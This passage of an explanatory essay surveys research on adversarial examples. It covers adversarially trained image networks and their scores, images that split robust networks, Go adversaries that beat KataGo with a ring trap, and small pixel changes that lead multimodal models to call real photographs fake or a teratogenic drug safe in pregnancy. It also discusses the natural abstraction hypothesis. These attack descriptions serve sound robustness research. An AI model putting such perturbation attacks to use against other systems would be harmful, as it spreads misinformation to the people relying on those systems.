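Robustness depended on both the size of the network and the strength of the attack used in training. Small networks could learn the ordinary task, but when trained against the multi-step attack they gave every picture the same label. This fits Christiano's guess that robustness requires a bigger network. Networks trained on one-step attacks that allowed large alterations learned to handle those alterations but had no resistance to the multi-step attack. The best CIFAR-10 network was right on 87.3 per cent of ordinary pictures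 and 45.8 per cent of pictures altered by up to 8/255.

### Current scores and their cost

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It lowers a network's score if somebody finds an attack that works better. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 94.78% | 0% |
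| Mądry and colleagues, as retested by RobustBench | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry from 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Leader in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading network dates from 2024, and its training used 300 million synthetic images. The runner-up scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but a more suitable attack lowered that to 73.10. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported 74.97 per cent, with 95.76 per cent on ordinary pictures, but it used only AutoAttack, so the first figure could fall too. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reported a record 71.0 per cent for a network with a billion parameters, trained on about a billion images.

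These are large gains over zero, but they have slowed. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said that progress on CIFAR-10 looked roughly linear up to 2020, then levelled off for four years. He said any five-year-old can do the task. The leading network still misclassifies about 26 per cent of pictures under attack, compared with about 6 per cent without any attack, so the alterations account for about 20 points.

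Robust networks also tend to be less accurate on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust networks from the leaderboard with conventional networks of the same or a similar design. The robust ones were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. Only two of 184 beat their conventional counterparts, each by about 0.4 points. The averages include many older networks, and about half the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the same one. Still, the direction is clear, and it complicates the claim that adversarial training brings networks closer to people. A network that loses accuracy on ordinary photographs disagrees more often there with people, who do well both on those photographs and under attack, though it disagrees with them less often under attack.

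### When attacks become readable

The most striking evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to people is the kind of change needed to fool them. Mądry and colleagues attacked their robust digit network with changes of up to 4.5 in L2 length, enough to turn 20 pixels from black to white, and remarked that such changes could confuse a person. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes attacks that erased part of a 9's loop to turn it into a 7 or a 4, and the middle of an 8's left side to turn it into a 3. Some meaningless speckle remained, but most of the change was where a human forger would have made it.

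Experiments with people also suggest that robust networks are closer to human perception than conventional ones. In the animal experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, only attacks designed on adversarially trained networks substantially changed what viewers saw. In 2020, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte made images on which a robust and a conventional network disagreed, and reported that people tended to agree with the robust one.

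Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, hypothesised that a model whose attacks typically look meaningful to people will also be robust, though such attacks do not prove robustness. They designed a defence around this idea, without adversarial training. Inspired by the eye's small movements, they gave the network several copies of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise and shifts. They also noticed that when an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, its middle layers still respond mostly as they do to a dog. So they trained a classifier on each of many layers and combined the scores by a rule that ignores the highest ones for each class, which stops one fooled layer from deciding the answer.

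Attacks on this network produced recognisable pictures of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. Adding adversarial training raised the figures to 78 and 51 per cent, which would have been records.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that much of this robustness was an illusion. The random noise and the combining rule make the loss so jagged that an attack following the gradient gets stuck, even when a small change to the picture would cause an error. Researchers call this gradient masking. To get round it, Zhang and colleagues attacked a version that averages the layers' scores, and they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They then fed the altered pictures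 to the real defence. Robust accuracy fell from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100.

Those are corrected figures. An earlier version of the re-evaluation put robust accuracy near zero because of an error that Fort (2025) described in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its allowed change from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so the total change could grow to 160/255. In Fort's preliminary test, a stronger version of the defence had more than 20 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. The corrected attack used only 100 test pictures and left out the adversarially trained versions because those networks were not public. Even so, the defence is far weaker than its first scores implied, and a network can have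 readable attacks without being robust.

Fort also argued that some of the remaining "failures" should not count as failures. At a lecture in 2024, Fort showed an audience two pictures altered within the 8/255 budget and offered a few possible labels. Most of the audience called the altered house a road and the altered sea a mountain, as the network did. If that happens often, robust accuracy understates how well a network matches people, because it counts such answers as errors. But two pictures and a short list of labels are weak evidence, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful changes looked meaningful but others did not.

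### Changes the training did not include

A perturbation budget covers one kind of change. On CIFAR-10, the usual L-infinity budget lets an attacker shift all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives an L2 length of about 1.7. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 rules that change out but allows a single value to move by 0.5, or about 127/255, which is sixteen times the L-infinity limit. A network trained on changes within one budget is therefore not trained on many of the changes the other allows.

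Training against one kind of change can give some resistance to other kinds. Wang and colleagues trained their network only against L-infinity changes, yet it beat earlier networks trained that way by 14.2 points against L2 changes and by 12.9 points against changes limited by the sum of the pixel differences. A larger change of the same kind can still defeat a network. The robust digit network of 2017 resisted changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the limit used in its training, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above that limit.

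Resisting one kind of change can also make a network worse at responding to another. Tramèr and colleagues found small changes that altered people's answers but not those of robust networks. This follows from adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its answer under any change within a set size limit, including changes that would alter people's answers.

### Images that divide robust networks

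Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust networks far from any photograph they had trained on. They took four ImageNet networks, all adversarially trained at 4/255, and searched for images on which two of them confidently disagreed. For each search they assigned category $A$, say a lion, to one network and category $B$, say a garbage truck, to the other, and minimised

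$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) - \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the probabilities the two networks assign. The total is low only if the first network is confident of a lion and the second of a truck.

The search adjusted 130 numbers that control an image generator trained on photographs, rather than the pixels themselves, so the results contained object-like forms instead of static. An evolutionary program proposed batches of candidates and shifted towards those that scored best. The researchers made three images for every combination of the six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of categories, for a total of 1,008.

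Sixty participants each judged 168 images, which gave ten judgements per image. They had no time limit and chose between the two categories that the networks had disagreed about. The researchers also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks with a participant, on images made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
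| Majority of the other participants with a participant, on the same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks with a participant, on images made with other pairs | 64.6–72.0% |
| The 17 further networks with a participant, average | 67.3% |
| Participants with one another, average | 81.3% |
| Networks with one another, average | 67.2% |

The design fixes the first row's average agreement across the four networks at 50 per cent, whatever people see, so that average is not evidence against the networks. The two networks behind each image always give opposite answers, and the participant must choose one of those answers, so exactly one network matches.

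The design allows the matches to be divided unevenly among the networks. If one network had placed the boundaries between categories where people do, it would have matched them nearly every time, and the images would have revealed only the other networks' errors. Reznik and colleagues simulated this case and found that such a network would have scored between 85.5 and 87.9 per cent. The other three would then have averaged about 38 per cent. Instead, all four scored about equally, and people did not reliably side with one network in any pair. Even on images that all ten participants classified alike, the four networks scored between 45.3 and 54.5 per cent. Each network therefore makes confident errors on images about which people agree, and none is clearly closer to people than the rest.

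The 17 additional networks are a fairer test because the design does not fix their scores. They agreed with people more than chance would predict, but 14 points less than two people agreed with each other. They also agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people. If robust networks had all learned the same non-human concept, they should have agreed with one another more. Much of the difference between these networks and people therefore seems to be specific to each network.

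The 14-point gap probably overstates the difference on less unusual images. The researchers selected images that divide robust networks, and these are likely to be hard for other networks trained in similar ways. Nobody searched for images that divide people. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that individual viewers may have their own weaknesses, which remain hidden because it is hard to aim an image at one person. The generator could also blend the two categories, and participants could not answer "neither". Still, ambiguity alone cannot explain the result, since the participants mostly agreed.

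Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more. Seventeen is a small sample for detecting such a trend, but there is good reason to expect a weak one. Adversarial training supplies the right answer only close to each photograph, and the network must generalize to everything farther away. Changing every value of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 moves it an L2 distance of about 6, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Salvatore and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation. Robust networks assign far narrower sets of pictures to each class than conventional ones do, but these sets are still wider than those existing photographs fill.

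Reznik and colleagues suggest training networks to model what pictures of each category look like, as well as to label them. On small pictures, such networks have predicted people's judgements better than networks trained only to label. Nobody has yet shown that this works for category boundaries at the scale of ImageNet.

### Adversarial training for values

Wei Dai doubts that developers can use adversarial training to teach human values. In a comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Dai objected that values have no equivalent of the limit on pixel changes that determines, for images, which attacks to allow and which labels are right.

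For values, the "attacker" is a powerful AI system searching for the situation that scores best. It could change anything about the world, so no short list of permitted changes would cover what it might do. A developer also can't assume that two slightly different situations are equally good. Another commenter gave the example of business plans, where a tiny change to a plan can lead to a tiny change in behaviour and then a huge change in profit. Training a network to label every plan "close to" a profitable one as profitable would teach it something false.

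Carlini argues that it is harder to train language models against failures than image networks, and harder to tell whether the training has worked. With images, the goal is easy to write down because the network should keep the original label, but nobody can write a formula that equals 1 whenever a language model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Carlini said it would take two days to find out whether a new image defence holds up, and that nobody could do the same for a language model. Even with a clear goal, the image field has struggled. In one case, Carlini changed a single character in the code for testing a published defence, and the defence's accuracy under attack dropped to 5 per cent.

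Carlini concedes, however, that text offers an attacker far fewer options than the continuous values of an image, so the problem might be easier even though checking a solution is harder. Developers can also train on whatever failures they find, without a complete list. Such training would answer Dai's objection if it generalised well beyond the listed cases, but the images on which robust networks disagree are evidence that it does not do so reliably in vision.

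Dai proposes going beyond adversarial training and first solving "metaphilosophy", which means understanding how philosophical reasoning works well enough to find and fix the errors in people's own values. One commenter replied that this looks unsolvable, because asking what is good already assumes the concepts in the question. The proposal is more a goal than a method, but it does point to an advantage of working with images, which is that researchers can treat human judgments as correct.

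## Larger models and superhuman Go programs

Most of the networks in these experiments are small by current standards, so one reply to the argument is that concept divergence is a fault of weak models and will fade as developers train larger ones on more data. Some people who make this reply think size and data are enough. Paul Christiano's 2018 version also called for adversarial training, and more recent versions add time for the model to reason before it answers.

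### Shape and texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks sorted 1,280 of these pictures into 16 categories. Counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard network.

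The training task explains much of this difference. A network that could only combine evidence from 9-by-9-pixel patches had the right label among its top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. A network can therefore do well on the usual test without learning what whole objects look like. The researchers repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these images, ResNet-50 chose the shape 81 per cent of the time.

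Scale seems to have a similar effect. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) describes a network that classified images by shape 87 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people and 20 to 30 per cent for most models. But the trend is not steady. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that the figure was significantly lower for an 8-billion-parameter CLIP-type model than for a 5-billion-parameter one, although the larger model was more accurate.

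The score is also hard to interpret because it is a ratio. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that recognises 80 per cent of the shapes and 20 per cent of the textures gets the same score as one that recognises 8 per cent of the shapes and 2 per cent of the textures. A higher score may only mean that a network has become worse at recognising textures.

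Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of putting two in conflict. When they smoothed away texture, a conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy. When they cut each picture into a grid of 36 squares and shuffled them, which destroys the outlines of an object's parts, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. So the network did depend on the shapes of small parts of objects. A ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62 per cent on the shuffled pictures, which closes about two-thirds of the gap with people without a larger network.

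Newer and larger models thus use cues more as people do, at least on pictures not designed to fool them, but they may still be just as easy to fool.

### Where attacks on accurate networks fall

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) searched for the smallest change to each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs that would alter a network's answer, and repeated this for 283 networks. More accurate networks generally needed larger changes, with a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and the L2 length of the change. The most accurate network needed changes about as large as adversarially trained networks did. The search took only three steps per attempt, so a more thorough one might find smaller changes. Some accurate networks take larger pictures, which increases the L2 length of any change, but this does not explain the trend, because the correlation was 0.72 under the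 L-infinity norm.

The researchers then compared the changes with maps in which people had marked the parts that help them recognise each object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels. The more accurate the network, the less the changes fell on those parts (a correlation of −0.53), and for the most accurate network they tended slightly to fall elsewhere. More accurate networks were harder to fool, but they did not rely on the same parts of the picture as people.

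Linsley and colleagues improved both measures together by adding a penalty to the loss when a network was sensitive to parts of a picture other than those people had marked. Successful attacks then distorted, for example, a monkey's face and left the background unchanged. The improvement came from training the network with information about which parts of a picture matter to people. Ordinary labels don't contain this information, and making a network larger doesn't add it.

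### What human-level robustness would cost

With adversarial training, the effect of scale is regular enough to extrapolate. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic pictures. They fitted the loss under attack to a formula that, for training pictures of perfect quality, is

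$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but $E$ stays the same.

Using the formula to plan their training, they produced the network that led the RobustBench leaderboard in April 2026, with a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent. The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips, which is hundreds of millions of times as much computation as their best network used. This supports Christiano's guess, but nobody could carry out that much computation with current methods. The extrapolation is also very uncertain because it spans so many orders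 of magnitude, and a better training method could change it.

The researchers wondered why networks would still get a tenth of the pictures wrong even with unlimited resources. Three of them looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would get all the other pictures right, the three scored 90.46 per cent on average, close to the ceiling predicted for networks. The researchers judged that 727 of the pictures no longer clearly showed the labelled object. For 39 per cent of those, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network.

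This gives firmer support to Fort's point that some "failures" of robust networks are pictures whose content has changed. But such pictures do not explain the gap between the network and people. Without them, the network's score rises to 79.49 per cent and the human score to 96.46 per cent, so the gap stays at about 17 points. Both human figures are rough, since they come from three members of the team. The attack also targeted the network, not them.

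### Language models and time to reason

An attack on a language model is a text written to make the model misclassify something or break its developers' rules. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured robustness on classification tasks such as spotting spam. Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently more robust. With adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more total computation. At every size tested, an attacker could maintain an advantage while using less additional computation than the defender. The trend across sizes suggested that the defender might eventually gain the advantage.

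Time to reason looked more promising, because a model can use it to check its first answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Giving the models more time to reason, without adversarial training for the tasks, reduced the success rate of many kinds of attack towards zero, though there were important exceptions. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found similar gains in openly available models, but longer reasoning made them less robust when attackers could see the intermediate reasoning.

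Altered images were one of the exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites OpenAI's results for a version of o1 that accepts images. Attacks designed for a different model fooled it 46 per cent of the time, and still 39 per cent of the time with the most reasoning OpenAI tried. McDonald and colleagues, who include Fort, proposed that reasoning helps only if training has prepared a model to make sense of the altered input.

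To test this, they gave the image-processing part of a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model some light adversarial training. Before the training, extra reasoning made the model only slightly more robust, but afterwards it helped significantly. In one example, an altered picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning and answered correctly. The original model mentioned the snout four times, stated that there wasn't one, and answered incorrectly.

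The original model could reason only from its first, distorted representation of the picture, whereas a person can look again. More reasoning therefore could not recover the information missing from that representation.

### Current models on altered images

Models that answer questions about pictures are now far larger than any CIFAR-10 network, but small changes to the pictures still fool them. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) took eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the moon landing, and changed each pixel value by up to 8/255. They then asked six models whether the events were real. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake in 37.5 per cent of trials, GPT 5.4 in 67.5 per cent, Grok 4.2 in 97.5 per cent, and a version of Gemini 3 in every trial.

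In another test, they altered photographs of ten celebrities to make models mistake each one for another of the ten. Four models failed to recognise the person in 84 to 96 per cent of cases, but named the intended person in only 22 to 54 per cent. It is evidently easier to stop a model recognising what a picture shows than to make it see a chosen alternative. Pictures with prominent writing were harder to alter successfully, probably because the models read the words. However, when the change was visible and four times the usual size, five models shown a box of an acne drug known to cause birth defects said every time that the drug was safe to take in pregnancy.

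Zhang and colleagues designed these changes on public image models, without access to the internal workings of the models they tested, so the patterns must be common to models from several companies. They used techniques that are about ten years old and chose the pictures by hand.

Later studies report very different success rates. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report rates of up to 97 per cent against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) altered the pictures in exercises to make a model give one particular wrong answer. Across five GPT models, the best settings worked only 8.7 per cent of the time on average, and the smallest versions were easier to steer than the larger ones. The high rates thus show what an attacker can achieve in favourable cases, and larger models within a family may be somewhat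 harder to fool.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik (2026) compared image-processing components from different sources to see which would make a complete model robust. The critical factor was adversarial training on a very large collection of images and text, rather than scale alone. This fits the results of McDonald and colleagues, and suggests that today's leading models are vulnerable partly because size alone does not make a model robust.

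### A superhuman program that misjudges a ring

An image classifier may be worse at seeing than people are. Testing Go programs avoids this complication, because the best ones play far better than any human. The rules also determine the right answer without human judgement and limit an attacker to legal moves.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it. KataGo, the strongest openly available program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. How deeply it searches depends on the number of "visits", roughly how many future positions it examines before each move.

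In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early, and only worked when KataGo did little or no searching. After they blocked this tactic, a new adversary found a more serious weakness and won 97 per cent of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, more than enough search to outplay the best humans. Training the new adversary took 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

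The adversary loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo by luring it into forming a large, ring-shaped group around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounding that group from outside. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. Often the estimate collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring. An amateur can see that the ring is a single group running out of empty points, and a beginner can easily learn to defend against the attack.

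Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but both programs are superhuman and the adversary had learned to predict only KataGo's moves. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. The expert also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to win. Other players have since used the strategy against several programs.

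### Attempts to repair the fault

KataGo's developer set a small share of the program's practice games to start from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 per cent of games against the repaired program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developer's own repair, after another year of training. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary looked for a winning attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up a representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The team trained a new adversary against each defended program.

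| Program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, practice from ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, and the final adversary needed 26 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. But nearly all the reliable new attacks still used a ring. These attacks varied the ring's size and the stones inside it, differences that hardly matter to a person. Each defended program had learned to handle the rings it had practised on, but had not learned a rule that covered new ones.

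Tseng and colleagues also found a different kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. It won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but was less effective when the program searched more. Nobody seems to have published a complete fix since.

### A wrong concept or too little calculation?

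KataGo may fail because it misjudges which groups are alive or because it doesn't look far enough ahead. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The adversary wins less often as KataGo searches more, and the win rate of one new attack on the program with nine rounds of training fell from 81 per cent at 512 visits to 4 per cent at 4,096.

Against the original KataGo, however, more than two thousand times as much search lowered the adversary's win rate only from 97 to 72 per cent. At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on high-end home equipment. A beginner who has heard about the trick can counter it with far less calculation. Search explores the moves the network recommends, so if the network rates a ring as almost certainly safe, the search is unlikely to examine how the ring might be captured.

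Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on a board containing a ring and on the same board with one stone changed to break the ring. In one late layer, a few units responded very differently, and training on ring positions changed the same units in a similar way. This makes a specific error in the learned rule a more likely explanation than a general lack of foresight. It also counts against the claim by Tseng and colleagues that Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes, because the network's activity changes when the ring closes, even though its estimate of whether the group is alive is wrong.

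KataGo's developer suggested that a convolutional network learns a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method breaks down on larger groups. The transformer has the same weakness, so convolution is not the cause. But a transformer may also learn a local method, because one is enough for almost every game that a program plays against itself. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since a program whose only opponent plays the way it does may never encounter the positions that would expose its mistake.

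The evidence favours the view that KataGo's concept of a living group differs from the human one, and that search partly corrects the resulting errors. KataGo evaluates the positions that normally arise very accurately but misjudges a recognisable type that almost never occurs. In one respect this is a stronger case than an altered photograph, because neither bad labels nor tiny changes to pixels can explain it. But KataGo learned only from its own games. A language model is trained on what people write about their mistakes, so it might be less likely to develop a blind spot that any beginner could point out.

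### What remains of the reply

Size and average skill are not enough to give a machine human concepts. KataGo was superhuman and lost to a program that amateurs beat, and the most accurate image networks became harder to fool while relying less on the parts of a picture that people use. Scale does seem to improve agreement with people on inputs that nobody has searched for to fool the model, but ordinary tests already measure that kind of agreement.

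Combining scale with adversarial training is a more serious proposal, because it made both image networks and Go programs harder to beat. Its weakness is that the defences generalise poorly to new attacks. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation, and over their nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover every ring of stones. That is plausible for Go, where a program can generate unlimited attacks and the rules decide who won, but it is harder to arrange where a person has to judge each case.

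Deliberation helps a system whose initial interpretation of the input is roughly right, and it helps most when it can reach a fact that does not depend on that interpretation. For example, a Go search eventually reaches positions where the stones have been captured, regardless of what the network estimated. A model reasoning about whether an outcome is good may have no such fact to check its judgment against.

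## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that every capable learner ends up with much the same concepts as people. If this is true, a machine's concept of a car, or of harm, should be close to the human one without anyone designing it to be. The hypothesis is the most hopeful reply to the argument from adversarial examples, but it also makes those examples harder to explain.

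### Information that matters far away

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth starts from physics. When balls bounce around in a closed box, their total energy, their number and the volume of the box stay the same, while chaos soon erases every other detail of where they began. Only those three numbers help anyone predict the balls much later. Similarly, a gear contains a vast number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle of rotation. If $X$ is the full state of a system and $Y$ is something far away in space or time, the summary $f(X)$ is enough when

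$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

Someone who knows the summary gains nothing by learning the remaining details. The abstraction is natural if the same summary works for almost anything far away.

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that most physical systems have short summaries of this kind. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of learners arrive at roughly the same summaries. John Maxwell proposed separating a strong version of convergence, in which there is one definitive set of concepts, from a weak one. In the weak version, there is a limited set of useful concepts, small enough that a machine which learns many concepts will probably learn ours among them.

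Wentworth had already applied the idea to values in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Evolution produced trees as haphazardly as it produced human values, yet networks trained only to predict often have a single unit or direction of activity that responds to trees. Wentworth argued that "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that people have values roughly as trees have branching patterns. He gave a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would develop a simple representation of human values.

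He later said that the estimate covered only the claim that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, and that he had since raised it to at least 85 per cent. He was less certain that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, mainly because values can differ widely between distant cultures. A machine might therefore share our concepts of a person, a promise and an injury, but not our concept of which outcomes are good.

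A network that represents human values might also fail to use that representation. Developers would train it on human judgements, which are only a proxy for values, and it could score better by predicting those judgements than by using its representation of values. Wentworth put the chance that training would lead a network to use such a representation at 10 to 20 per cent, even if the representation were simple.

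### How defenders explain adversarial examples

An image classifier that calls an altered car an ostrich looks like a counterexample to the claim that machines learn human-compatible concepts. One answer is that such networks are at an intermediate stage in a progression sketched by Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. In his sketch, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused substitutes, a stage that some writers call the "valley of confused abstractions". Models near human ability should be easier to understand again, but beyond that level their concepts may grow strange. Del Rivo (2022), in *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, doubts that this will happen to perceptual concepts such as "dog", because there may be no better way to recognise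 dogs than by the features people use.

If adversarial examples belong to the valley, they should fade as models approach and pass human ability. The evidence so far suggests otherwise. KataGo is far better than any human player but still misjudges rings of stones, and attacks on more accurate image networks fall less on the parts of a picture that people use. A defender of the hypothesis can reply that it concerns learners with general abilities, while both kinds of system are narrow.

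A better answer is that the training data lack most of what people experience. ImageNet consists of still photographs, whereas people learn from moving, three-dimensional scenes that they can walk through and touch. This fits Wentworth's definition well, because the faint patterns that attackers exploit don't survive at a distance, and blur or a change of angle wipes them out. Such patterns help a classifier label a photograph from its own pixels, but they don't help a learner predict what will happen across a room. The finding that non-robust features lose most of their usefulness when networks learn without labels also supports this answer.

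However, more data of the same kind would not supply what is missing, and the learning method may also matter. One reader of Wentworth's 2021 post pointed out that the outputs of deep networks seem to vary less smoothly with their inputs than human perception does. A theorem about convergence might therefore need conditions on how the learner learns as well as on what it observes.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that learners with similar data and similar pressures may converge on concepts that a different sort of learner would never form. The essay's analogy is with sharks and dolphins, which have similar bodies because both must move quickly through water. But both also have a spine, and squid, which have none, hunt in the same water with quite different bodies. Networks trained on photographs learn to recognise apples and agree with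 people about natural images, but the agreement fails once someone searches for images that exploit the difference. The larger concern in the essay is that a model's concept of "good" could behave the same way, matching ours in a great many cases but diverging from it under strong optimisation.

On this reading, networks can converge with one another and still differ from people. Attacks that transfer from one network to another show that networks share regularities which people ignore. This overlap is limited, because attacks transfer poorly between networks trained by different methods, and on images chosen to make networks disagree, adversarially trained networks agreed with one another no more than with people. The essay's main example of a more human-like concept is also weak. It relies on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's multi-resolution networks, and later attacks cut those networks' robust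 accuracy to a fraction of the original figure.

### Measuring whether networks converge

The best-known evidence for convergence is that as vision models and language models grow, their measures of the distances between items become more alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) reported this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They proposed that pictures and text are projections of one underlying reality, and that networks trained on either will come to share a statistical model of it.

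Researchers cannot compare two networks' internal activity number by number, because the networks have different units in different arrangements. Instead they give both networks the same items and compare how each network relates the items to one another. For example, a vision model receives 1,024 photographs and a language model receives their captions. For each item $i$, the researchers list the $k$ items whose representations are closest to it, which gives a set $A_i$ for one network and $B_i$ for the other. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of neighbours, over all $n$ items, that the two sets have in common:

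$$S = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|A_i\cap B_i|$$

If $k$ is 10 and the networks share three neighbours per item on average, the score is 0.3. Unrelated networks would score about $k/(n-1)$, which is 0.01 here.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses more of the information. It starts with a table for each network of how similar every item is to every other, and measures how closely the two tables match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such scores rise with the size of the networks even when the networks have nothing in common. For two layers of $d$ units whose activity is independent random noise, CKA over $n$ items is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 items, that is 0.2 for layers of 256 units and 0.8 for layers of 4,096. Real activity is less evenly spread, which makes the effect smaller, but wide networks still look more alike than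 they are. Depth raises the scores further, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, and repeating the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They set the new zero at the score that only 5 per cent of the shuffled runs exceeded. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between the CKA score and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the average trend with size disappeared. For the nearest-neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that as networks improve, they become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how far apart they place them.

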